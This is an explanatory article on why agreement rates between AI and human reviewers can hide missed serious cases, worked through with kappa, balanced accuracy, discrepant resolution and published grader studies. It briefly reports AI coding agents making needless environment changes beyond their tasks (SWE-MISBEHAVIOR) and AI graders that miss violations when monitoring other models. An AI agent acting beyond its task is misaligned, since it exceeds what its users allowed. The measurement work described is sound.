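# How High Agreement Between AI and Human Reviewers Can Hide Serious Errors

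## What an agreement rate is

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. Statisticians also call it percent agreement, and researchers who test AI systems often call it exact match. The measure is older than AI. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) recounts that researchers have documented since the 1940s that doctors read the same X-ray differently. Counting the matches is the simplest way to measure the problem. Today one of the two reviewers is often an AI system that reads X-rays, checks social media posts against a platform's rules, or marks another AI system's answers. A person reviews the same cases, and the developer or the buyer counts how often the two verdicts match. A high rate, say 95%, becomes an argument for letting the AI work with less supervision.

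A high agreement rate can be accurate even when the AI fails on most of the few cases where a mistake does harm. An invented example shows how this can happen.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of them show a condition that needs treatment the same day. Call those 100 images dangerous and the other 9,900 harmless. A radiologist reads all of them and gets every one right. An AI system reads the same images, flags 40 of the dangerous ones, and misses the other 60. It also wrongly flags 99 of the harmless ones.

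| | Radiologist: dangerous | Radiologist: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the image | 40 | 99 | 139 |
| AI does not flag it | 60 | 9,801 | 9,861 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 40 + 9,801 = 9,841 images, an agreement rate of 98.4%. Yet the AI has found fewer than half of the patients who needed help. Splitting the table by column shows this. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a reviewer flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that a reviewer leaves unflagged, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%.

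The agreement rate is so close to the specificity because the base rate is low. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that belong to the class of interest, and in this pile it is 1%. If the AI had missed all 100 dangerous images instead of 60, its agreement rate would have dropped by only 0.4 percentage points.

A reviewer who never flags anything would match the radiologist on all 9,900 harmless images and miss every dangerous one, yet would score 99%, higher than the AI. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta and Cambridge, write in *Balanced Accuracy* that when one class is much larger than the other, a classifier can score well by always choosing the larger class. They add that such imbalanced data are common in safety evaluations.

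The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's worry, as McHugh recounts in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, was that raters who do not know the answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) therefore sets the observed agreement, p_o, against p_e, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

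In the example, the AI flags 1.39% of the images and the radiologist flags 1%. If both flagged images at random at those rates, they would both flag an image with probability 0.0139 × 0.01, or about 0.0001, and both pass it with probability 0.9861 × 0.99, or about 0.9762. Chance agreement is the sum of these, about 0.9764. The observed agreement of 0.9841 is 0.0077 above chance, and perfect agreement would be 0.0236 above it. Kappa is the ratio of these two differences, about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For the reviewer who never flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.99, so kappa is exactly 0.

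A scale by Landis and Koch, which many researchers use, rates a kappa of 0.33 as "fair". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a validation study of a childcare questionnaire, notes that Landis and Koch described their own cut-offs as arbitrary. Large gaps between agreement rates and kappa are common. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an agreement rate of 85% and a kappa of about 0.48 on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. Kappa can also mislead, since it tends to fall when a condition is rare.

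In one test, an AI grader behaved like the reviewer who never flags anything. An AI grader is a language model that scores or judges another model's output, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code that predicts risks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. They used an AI grader to check, among other things, whether each model's explanation described its own code accurately. To test the grader on the newer models, they compared its labels with an author's on 105 responses. The two agreed on 102, or 97%, but the grader had called every explanation accurate. It therefore missed all three that the author had found inaccurate, and kappa was 0. The 97% agreement rate alone would not have revealed these misses. Three cases are too few to prove that the grader cannot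 detect such errors. In a further sample of 45 responses, which Zhang and Coston picked for unusual methods and hard scoring decisions, the two agreed on 43 and kappa was about 0.65, so the grader must have marked some explanations as inaccurate. Zhang and Coston reported the misses themselves and interpreted their agreement figures alongside the disagreements.

### Which disagreements matter

The AI and the radiologist disagree on 159 of the 10,000 X-rays, and the agreement rate gives all 159 the same weight. In 60 of these cases, a patient goes home without urgent treatment. In the other 99, a radiologist spends a few minutes taking a second look at a healthy patient's image.

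A serious case is one in which a wrong verdict does substantial harm. Evaluators have to settle what counts as serious before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss the cases the AI missed as minor. A disagreement between the AI and the human is decisive if it changes what happens to a person or a system in a way that matters. This depends partly on the procedure around the AI. The 60 misses change little for the patients if a second doctor reads every image that the AI passes and catches them the same day, but they change a great deal if nobody looks again. False alarms can be decisive too, and 99 of them can do considerable harm if a flag leads straight to an operation or to the deletion of somebody's account.

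The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly missed positives or extra ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, illustrates this with two invented tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In each example, 572 people take the new test and an established one, and the results agree for 552 of them, or 96.5%. Test A misses 19 of the 59 people who test positive on the established test. Test B misses one of 41 but gives 19 extra positives. A hospital that compared the two by overall agreement would have no reason to prefer either, which is why the FDA discourages manufacturers from reporting that figure on its own.

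### Agreement and correctness

Unlike the radiologist in the example, who is always right, real reviewers make mistakes, and an AI that agrees with them may be making the same ones. To find out who is right, evaluators need a reference standard, a verdict they treat as correct, such as an expert panel's decision or a later diagnosis. The FDA reserves the terms sensitivity and specificity for comparisons with such a standard. When a manufacturer can only compare a new test with another imperfect one, the arithmetic is the same, but the FDA wants the results called positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement.

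The guidance gives an example in which 220 people are assessed with a new test, an older fallible test and a reference standard. The new and old tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. Both are wrong about seven of those 211. Six have the condition but test negative on both, and one is healthy but tests positive on both. An evaluator who looked only at the disagreements would miss these seven cases. The nine disagreements mostly favor the new test, which is right in eight of them. A new method that is better than the established one must disagree with it in some cases, which lowers its agreement rate.

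When the human verdict is a matter of judgement, the agreement rate can depend heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 healthcare studies, describes an AI grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether 50 AI responses were appropriate, and agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.47, which the paper attributes partly to lopsided labels). All four AI graders in that study were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Statisticians distinguish between reliability, which is consistency between measurements, and validity, which is whether the measurements capture what they should. An agreement rate is evidence of reliability, but it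 is evidence of validity only to the extent that the human verdicts can be trusted as a reference standard.

### Why the figure is popular, and what rests on it

Agreement rates are appealing partly because they save time and money. Many organisations already have human verdicts on file, whereas expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, as Li and colleagues note, and a later diagnosis can take months or years to arrive. Calculating the rate also takes only a single division, which readers can follow without statistical training.

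An AI can agree with humans about as often as they agree with each other and still not be a fair substitute for one of them. Two people might differ mostly on borderline cases while the AI and the people differ on flagrant ones, and the two agreement rates could still be nearly equal. People still find the comparison persuasive because two humans never agree completely. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports 86.7% agreement between its AI grader and six human annotators, and 88.9% between pairs of humans. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, with kappa as its main measure, to justify AI grading of a whole benchmark.

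In medicine, whether a laboratory may use a new test depends partly on agreement. Westgard, Garrett and Schilling (2020) describe the routine in *Estimating Clinical Agreement for a Qualitative Test*, written for laboratories introducing Covid-19 tests. The laboratory runs at least 30 positive and 30 negative specimens and compares the results with known ones. They advise laboratories to judge a test by its positive and negative agreement, not by overall agreement. Overall agreement is still reported for AI in the clinic, for instance in the 99.2% figure that accompanies Utah's prescription pilot.

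In content moderation, the decision is how much review to take away from people. Meta was aiming to move more than 90% of review to AI for some content formats by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The company's public defence cites errors and sensitivity rather than an agreement rate. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they enforce against violating content, and find 10% more actual violations. Both claims presuppose a reference standard, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

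AI developers use graders to measure how often a model breaks a rule or completes a task, and these measurements inform decisions about releasing models, as Collot and colleagues point out. Whether a grader qualifies can depend on which agreement statistic its users choose. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written situation reports for humanitarian work, required agreement of at least 0.7 with human labels but did not name the statistic. Four AI graders all passed on raw agreement (79% to 91%), but only one passed on kappa (0.59 to 0.80).

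### When the agreement rate is a fair summary

The agreement rate loses little information when the classes are about equally common and errors in either direction are about equally serious. Collot and colleagues, who argue against plain accuracy for most grading, accept it for tasks in which a grader picks the better of two answers. Such comparisons produce balanced labels by construction, and wrongly preferring the left-hand answer is normally no worse than wrongly preferring the right-hand one.

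A balanced sample also makes a weak reviewer easy to spot. If 5,000 of the 10,000 images in the X-ray example were dangerous, the AI, still with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would match the radiologist on 2,000 dangerous and 4,950 harmless images, for an agreement rate of 69.5%. A laboratory that follows the recipe of 30 positive and 30 negative specimens gets much of this protection from its study design, whichever percentage it reports.

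A mediocre agreement rate can also be good enough if no single verdict matters much. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) ranks AI models by how accurately they fill in bibliography fields, such as the publication type or an article's identifier. Its AI grader agreed with a human on 419 of 521 fields, or 80.4%, and kappa was 0.67, short of the 0.70 that researchers often ask for. The researchers then repeated the ranking without the AI grader, using only the 94.1% of fields that a program could grade by matching text, and the order of the models stayed the same. The agreement rate was good enough here because a mislabelled bibliography field harms nobody and the researchers checked that the grader's errors did not change the ranking.

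## The mathematics of agreement when serious cases are rare

Evaluators usually publish an agreement rate without the number of serious cases the AI missed. A short formula connects the two and gives the largest number of misses consistent with a published rate.

### The agreement formula and its worst case

Assume for now that the human reviewer is always right, and let p be the base rate of serious cases. The AI can match the human in two ways. It can flag a serious case, which happens in p × sensitivity of all cases, or it can pass a harmless one, which happens in (1 − p) × specificity of them. Adding the two gives

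agreement = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

The agreement rate is therefore a weighted average, and the base rate sets the weights. This is why agreement in the X-ray example was so close to the specificity.

Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, applies the formula to two hypothetical tests in a population where 20% of people have a condition. One test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. The other gives a positive result to 5% of people whether or not they have the condition, so its results carry no information. Both tests have an agreement rate of 77%. Biswas, a statistician at the FDA, also shows that a single test's agreement rate changes with how common the condition is. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an agreement rate of 89% where one person in ten has the condition and 81% where nine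 in ten have it. Two hospitals could therefore run the same AI and publish different agreement rates only because the condition is more common among one hospital's patients.

The worst case follows from subtracting both sides from 1:

1 − agreement = p × (share of serious cases missed) + (1 − p) × (share of harmless cases flagged)

Someone who knows only the agreement rate and the base rate has one equation with two unknowns. The share of missed serious cases is largest when there are no false alarms at all, so that every disagreement is a miss:

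largest possible share missed = (1 − agreement) / p

The result cannot exceed 1, since an AI cannot miss more serious cases than there are. With 99% agreement and a 1% base rate, the result is 1, so the AI may have missed every serious case.

| Agreement rate | 10% of cases serious | 5% serious | 1% serious | 0.1% serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
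| 99% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

*Largest share of serious cases that the AI may have missed.*

If 1% of cases are serious, a buyer would need an agreement rate of 99.9% to be sure, from that rate alone, that an AI misses no more than one serious case in ten. This figure assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement is a serious case the AI missed. Most AI systems with 99% agreement probably catch some of the serious cases, but the buyer needs other evidence to know that.

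Some of the behaviour that AI graders look for is much rarer than 1%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run code, and used an AI grader to flag needless changes to the computer environment, such as installing packages the task did not require. For the agent smolagents running on GPT-5, the grader flagged such changes in 0.17% of code-writing tasks. If that is the true rate, a grader could agree with human reviewers on 99.8% of tasks without catching a single violation. But the 0.17% comes from the AI grader itself, so it could be low because the grader missed most violations.

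### Random and one-directional disagreement

If disagreements are proportionally as common among serious cases as among harmless ones, sensitivity, specificity and agreement are all the same number. An agreement rate of 98% then means that the AI gets 98% of the serious cases right, which is how people naturally read it.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous, and a grader disagrees with the human reviewers on 20, which gives 98% agreement. If those 20 disagreements fall at random, about one will be a missed danger and 19 will be false alarms. If they are all false alarms, the grader catches all 50 dangerous cases, and someone has to look at 20 harmless ones. If they are all missed dangers, the grader still has 98% agreement but fails to catch 20 of the 50 dangerous cases, or 40%.

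Developers who tune an AI for high agreement push it towards the under-flagging pattern. Many classifiers give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a developer raises the threshold, so that the AI stops flagging a group of cases of which 30% are serious. The AI now misses those serious cases, but it also stops wrongly flagging the other 70%, so its agreement rate goes up. The rate keeps rising as long as fewer than half of the cases in each group dropped are serious. Agreement is therefore highest when the AI flags only cases that are more likely than not to be serious. At that threshold, it would pass an X-ray with a 30% chance of showing an emergency, which a hospital is unlikely to want.

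Equal numbers of misses and false alarms don't show that disagreement is random, either. With 10 of each in the test set above, the grader misses 20% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless ones. McNemar's test, a standard tool, checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Biswas advises against using it to establish agreement, because people mistake a failure to find a difference for proof that two tests are equivalent. In one example, two tests disagree on all 37 people, 19 in one direction and 18 in the other, and McNemar's test detects no difference between them.

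### The kappa paradox

Cohen's kappa exposes a reviewer who never flags anything, but it behaves oddly when serious cases are rare.

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a 90% agreement rate at any base rate. When half the cases are serious, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. When 1% are serious, the grader flags 10.8% of all cases, most of them harmless. Chance agreement is then 0.108 × 0.01 + 0.892 × 0.99, or about 0.884, and kappa falls to about 0.14, even though the grader recognises each kind of case as well as before. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows more generally that when two raters are each as accurate on positive cases as on negative ones, their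 agreement rate doesn't depend on the base rate, but their kappa shrinks to 0 as the base rate approaches 0 or 1.

The low kappa partly reflects a real weakness in the grader. Among 10,000 cases with 100 serious ones, this grader catches 90 and wrongly flags 990, so about 92% of its flags are false. Anyone who had to act on those flags could reasonably call the grader poor. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider the complaints about kappa exaggerated, partly because any reasonable measure must depend on how common positive ratings are.

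Kappa is a bad guide, though, for somebody who mainly wants to avoid missed emergencies. The AI in the earlier X-ray example had a kappa of 0.33 but missed 60 of 100 dangerous images, while the grader with a kappa of 0.14 would miss only 10.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when the disagreements all run in one direction. Suppose an AI and a human review 100 cases, both flag 5, both pass 75, and they disagree on 20. If 10 of the 20 are misses and 10 are false alarms, the AI has missed 10 of the human's 15 positives, and kappa is 0.22. If all 20 are misses, the AI has missed 20 of the human's 25 positives, yet kappa rises to 0.27. Kappa rises because two raters who flag at different rates would agree less often by chance, so the formula subtracts less from the same agreement rate.

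Researchers who evaluate AI graders account for skewed labels in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares AI safety graders with one another, reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures because skewed labels can deflate the corrected ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately skewed test sets and instead reports raw agreement and two measures that are less sensitive to skew, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

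### What the alternatives still hide

We can test the alternative measures on the two graders that each disagree with humans on 20 of 1,000 cases. A useful measure should distinguish the grader that misses 40% of the serious cases from the one that misses none.

| Measure | Over-flagging grader (20 false alarms) | Under-flagging grader (20 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 |
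| Gwet's AC1 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.9% | 80.0% |
| Positive agreement | 100% | 60% |
| Negative agreement | 97.9% | 100% |
| Cost-weighted error, if a miss costs 50 times a false alarm | 20 | 1,000 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, **PABAK** (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

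**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but replaces the chance term with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the two raters flag. Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure, and takes lopsided labels as a sign that they rarely guessed. When positives are rare, the chance term is close to 0 and AC1 stays close to the agreement rate. The reviewer who flags none of the 10,000 X-rays gets an AC1 of 0.99. In the table above, the under-flagging grader even has a slightly higher AC1.

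Vach and Gerke point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters who both flag cases at rate π would *disagree*. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They conclude that nobody should use the labels Landis and Koch wrote for kappa to interpret AC1.

In Gwet's own motivating example, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, all of them positive, for an agreement rate of 94.4%. Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient closely related to kappa, is slightly below zero, which Gwet considers absurd for raters who agree so often. AC1 is about 0.94. But one rater labelled two people negative, and the other labelled five different people negative. If the negatives were the serious cases, a score near zero would be a fair warning, because the raters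 did not agree on a single one.

The best experimental evidence for AC1 comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars, a task with known right answers, and resampled the ratings into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgements. They defined each session's true reliability as the agreement rate minus an allowance for lucky guesses. The plain agreement rate predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of the variation, but was too high by an average of 13 percentage points. AC1 accounted for 72% and came closest to the true values, while kappa accounted for 31%. In sessions where one answer was right 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

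These results are evidence against using kappa to estimate how consistent raters are across all cases, but they have little bearing on missed emergencies. True reliability in the experiment weights every judgement equally, and the difficulty of a judgement depended on how similar the two longest bars were, not on whether the right answer was rare. An AI reviewer may well find rare cases harder than common ones.

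**Krippendorff's alpha** can handle any number of raters, which makes it popular for comparing several AI graders at once. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, it is almost the same as kappa and shares kappa's weakness. It also averaged 0.04 in Zhao and colleagues' most skewed sessions.

Kappa and alpha rank the two graders in the right order, but both scores look respectable. On Landis and Koch's scale, as presented in the University of York teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, 0.82 is "almost perfect" and 0.74 is "substantial". According to the page, such scales don't help much with the clinical meaning of an assessment.

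**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing between AI graders. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses (8.3%) break a rule. The first grader misses 20 of these violations and the second misses 36. The second still has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raises fewer false alarms. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

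Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different AI models misbehave, and they show mathematically that the grader with the highest balanced accuracy best preserves the differences between models. But a grader that is better for this purpose can still miss most individual violations. In another of their examples, one grader scores higher than another on balanced accuracy, by 61% to 60%, but misses 150 of 200 violations. A grader with a high score can also greatly overestimate how common violations are. The grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it would give a violation rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%.

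Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of cases are serious, there are 99 harmless cases for each serious one, so a single miss lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. This ratio depends only on how rare serious cases are, regardless of how much damage a miss does.

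**Positive and negative agreement** are the two percentages the FDA asks for. They fully distinguish the two graders and show which way each one errs. Their main weakness is that the positive percentage is based on few cases when positives are rare. In the FDA's example with 220 people, 40 of 44 positives match, or 90.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.8% to 96.4%. The positive percentage also counts all positives equally, so an AI that catches the mild emergencies and misses the fatal ones can still score well.

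**Cost-weighted error** makes the judgement about harm explicit. The evaluator decides how many false alarms would be as harmful as one miss, multiplies the number of misses by that weight and adds the false alarms. The X-ray AI had 60 misses and 99 false alarms. The grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have 10 misses and 990 false alarms on the same images. If both kinds of error count equally, the X-ray AI is far better, with a total of 159 against 1,000. The other grader does better once a miss counts as more than about 18 false alarms. Publishing a total without the weight hides the judgement behind it, and an evaluator who sets the weight after seeing the results can often choose which grader comes out ahead. Reporting the weight at which the two graders tie lets readers apply their own view of the harm.

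### Reviewing only the disagreements

Evaluators often send the disagreements to a further reviewer and count those settled in the AI's favour as agreement. This practice, called discrepant resolution, seems fair, since the original human may have been wrong. Let d be the share of all cases in which the AI and the human disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the further reviewer sides with the AI. The original agreements make up 1 − d of the cases, and the reviewer adds dq:

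reported rate = 1 − d + dq = 1 − d(1 − q)

The reported agreement rate cannot be lower than the original because q, the share of disagreements the reviewer decides in the AI's favor, cannot be negative. The FDA notes that even replacing the reviewer with a coin flip would raise the rate. Coin flips would decide about half of the disagreements in the AI's favor, raising 98% agreement to about 99%.

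The increase is built in because nobody looks again at the agreed cases, where the AI and the human may both be wrong. Suppose the reviewer checks those too and finds that both were wrong in a share e of them. The share of all cases that the AI gets right is then

1 − d(1 − q) − (1 − d)e

The AI's accuracy after review is lower than the original agreement rate whenever the number of agreed cases found to be wrong exceeds the number of disagreements decided in the AI's favor. If the original agreement rate is 98% and the reviewer sides with the AI in half of the disagreements, accuracy falls below 98% once the reviewer overturns slightly more than 1% of the agreed cases.

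The two tests agreed on 95.9% of the FDA's 220 people. Resolving only the nine disagreements, eight of them in the new test's favour, raises the new test's apparent accuracy to 99.5%. Also counting the seven people on whom both tests were wrong lowers it to 96.4%, its true accuracy.

The effect on the ill patients is larger. According to the revised table, the new test finds 45 of the 46 people with the condition, or 97.8%. It actually finds 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Six of the seven people it missed do not appear as misses in the table because the older test missed them too.

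Resolving disagreements can still show which of the two methods is right more often, though not by how much, if the reviewer's verdict is a true reference standard. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and wants at least some of the agreed cases checked as well. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that resolving only the disagreements is generally not recommended, because the resulting estimates are biased.

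### Shared errors and noisy labels

The assumption that the human is always right can now go. When there are only two possible verdicts, an AI and a human disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Let h be the share of cases the human gets wrong, m the share the AI gets wrong, and s the share they both get wrong. Then

agreement = 1 − h − m + 2s

Shared errors raise the agreement rate. In the FDA's example, the older test is wrong about 15 people and the new test about eight, including seven that the older test also gets wrong. The tests therefore disagree about 15 + 8 − 14 = 9 people.

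Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases. An AI that is never wrong will agree with them 95% of the time. An AI that is also wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the humans, will agree with them 90.5% of the time, including the 0.25% of cases where both are wrong. A third AI, trained on the reviewers' past verdicts until it reproduces all their mistakes, will agree with them 100% of the time, more often than the AI that is never wrong, despite being wrong in 5% of cases.

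An agreement rate higher than the humans' own accuracy is therefore evidence of AI error. If an AI agrees 98% of the time with reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, the formula puts the AI's error rate between 3% and 7%, which is higher than the 2% an evaluator might guess from the agreement rate alone. The error rate is 3% if the AI makes only mistakes that the humans also make, and 7% if it repeats every human mistake and adds some of its own.

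Errors in the human labels distort the figures much more when a class is rare. Imagine 10,000 cases, of which 100 are serious, and human reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. They flag 90 of the serious cases and, by mistake, 99 harmless ones. A perfect AI flags exactly the 100 serious cases. Its overall agreement with the humans is 98.9%, but it matches only 90 of their 189 flags, so its positive agreement is 48%. If the human labels are treated as correct, the perfect AI appears to miss more than half of the serious cases.

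The FDA demonstrates the same effect by quadrupling the number of healthy people in its example, which lowers the base rate from 23.2% to 7% without changing either test. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8% because the older test's false positives now make up a larger share of all its positives. Positive agreement doesn't have the overall rate's weighting problem, but it still depends on the base rate whenever the human labels contain errors.

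A low positive agreement can therefore mean that the AI misses serious cases or that the humans flag harmless ones. Statisticians can correct for the humans' mistakes if they know how often the humans make them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven such methods, one of which gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single estimate. But often nobody knows the humans' error rates, and measuring them requires the reference standard that the evaluators were trying to do without.

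## Studies that compare AI graders with human labels

AI models became popular as graders after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench set and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other (81%). Zheng and colleagues concluded that AI graders can approximate human preferences at scale.

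### The ties that MT-Bench left out

The people and GPT-4 could also call a tie. Both headline figures exclude ties, but Zheng and colleagues reported the figures with ties included as well.

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% of 859 | 81% of 479 |
| First question, ties included | 66% of 1,343 | 63% of 721 |
| Second question, ties left out | 85% of 864 | 82% of 474 |
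| Second question, ties included | 66% of 1,325 | 67% of 707 |

Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them, so some of the drop comes from having a third option. But leaving out ties also removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons on the first question, or 36%, and agreement on those was poor. GPT-4 and the humans matched on about 886 of the 1,343 comparisons and on about 730 of the 859 without ties, which leaves about 156 matches among the 484. So when at least one of them called a tie, the other did too only about a third of the time. Two humans both called a tie in a little over a quarter of such cases.

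To guard against bias from answer order, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its preference changed. Some ties were therefore inconsistent verdicts, and leaving out ties removes these from the grader's score. This raises the scores of weaker graders most. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with voters 87% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for an early Claude model. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 54% and 53%. Someone choosing a grader from the first set of figures would see little difference between the three.

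GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, whether or not ties are counted. Later summaries make it easy to misread the 85% as a share of all comparisons. For example, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations with AI models, puts GPT-4's alignment with human preferences at "roughly 80%" in a sentence that doesn't mention ties.

The 85% is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were similarly good and almost 100% when one was much better. GPT-4 was far worse at marking mathematics. In a separate test with ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem first and gave it that solution to use while grading,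 the failures fell to three.

When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may well have been right in some of these cases, but the exercise covered only disagreements, so it has the same weakness as discrepant resolution.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

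In *Reliability without Validity*, Justin Norman, Michael Rivera and Alex Hughes repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 AI graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and two other benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer has already been marked as better.

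| Grader | MT-Bench: agreement, kappa | JudgeBench: agreement, kappa | RewardBench: agreement, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.457 | 81.2%, 0.606 | 94.0%, 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, 0.451 | 66.7%, 0.309 | 88.3%, 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |

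*Five of the 21 graders.*

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 34 and 41 points below the agreement rate for every grader. The three researchers summarise this as 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to balanced labels. They argue that two raters often agree by chance when "A", "B" and "tie" are about equally common, which lowers kappa.

This is inconsistent with the arithmetic, because balanced labels make chance agreement low. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 1/3, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.78. With two equally common labels, kappa is 0.70. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. With two labels, each rater would have to use the same more common label about 83% of the time.

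A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different cases. The paper's agreement rate leaves out items that the human called a tie, but its definition of kappa does not exclude them. If kappa includes the ties, a value of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement rate of 1/3 + 0.48 × 2/3, or about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 would then come from the ties and 17 from the correction for chance. If a third of the human verdicts were ties, the graders matched only about a quarter of them. Their most common error on MT-Bench would be picking a winner where people saw a tie, which seldom does harm when the question is which chatbot answer is nicer.

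The results on RewardBench support the same conclusion. The gap between agreement and kappa averages only about 10 points there because the graders make few mistakes. The paper attributes the small gap to less balanced labels, but the researchers had shuffled the answers so that the better one was equally likely to come first or second, which makes the labels balanced. With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the gap equals the error rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, this formula gives a kappa of 0.886, and the measured value was 0.879. The paper's advice to publish kappa next to agreement is still reasonable, provided both cover the same cases.

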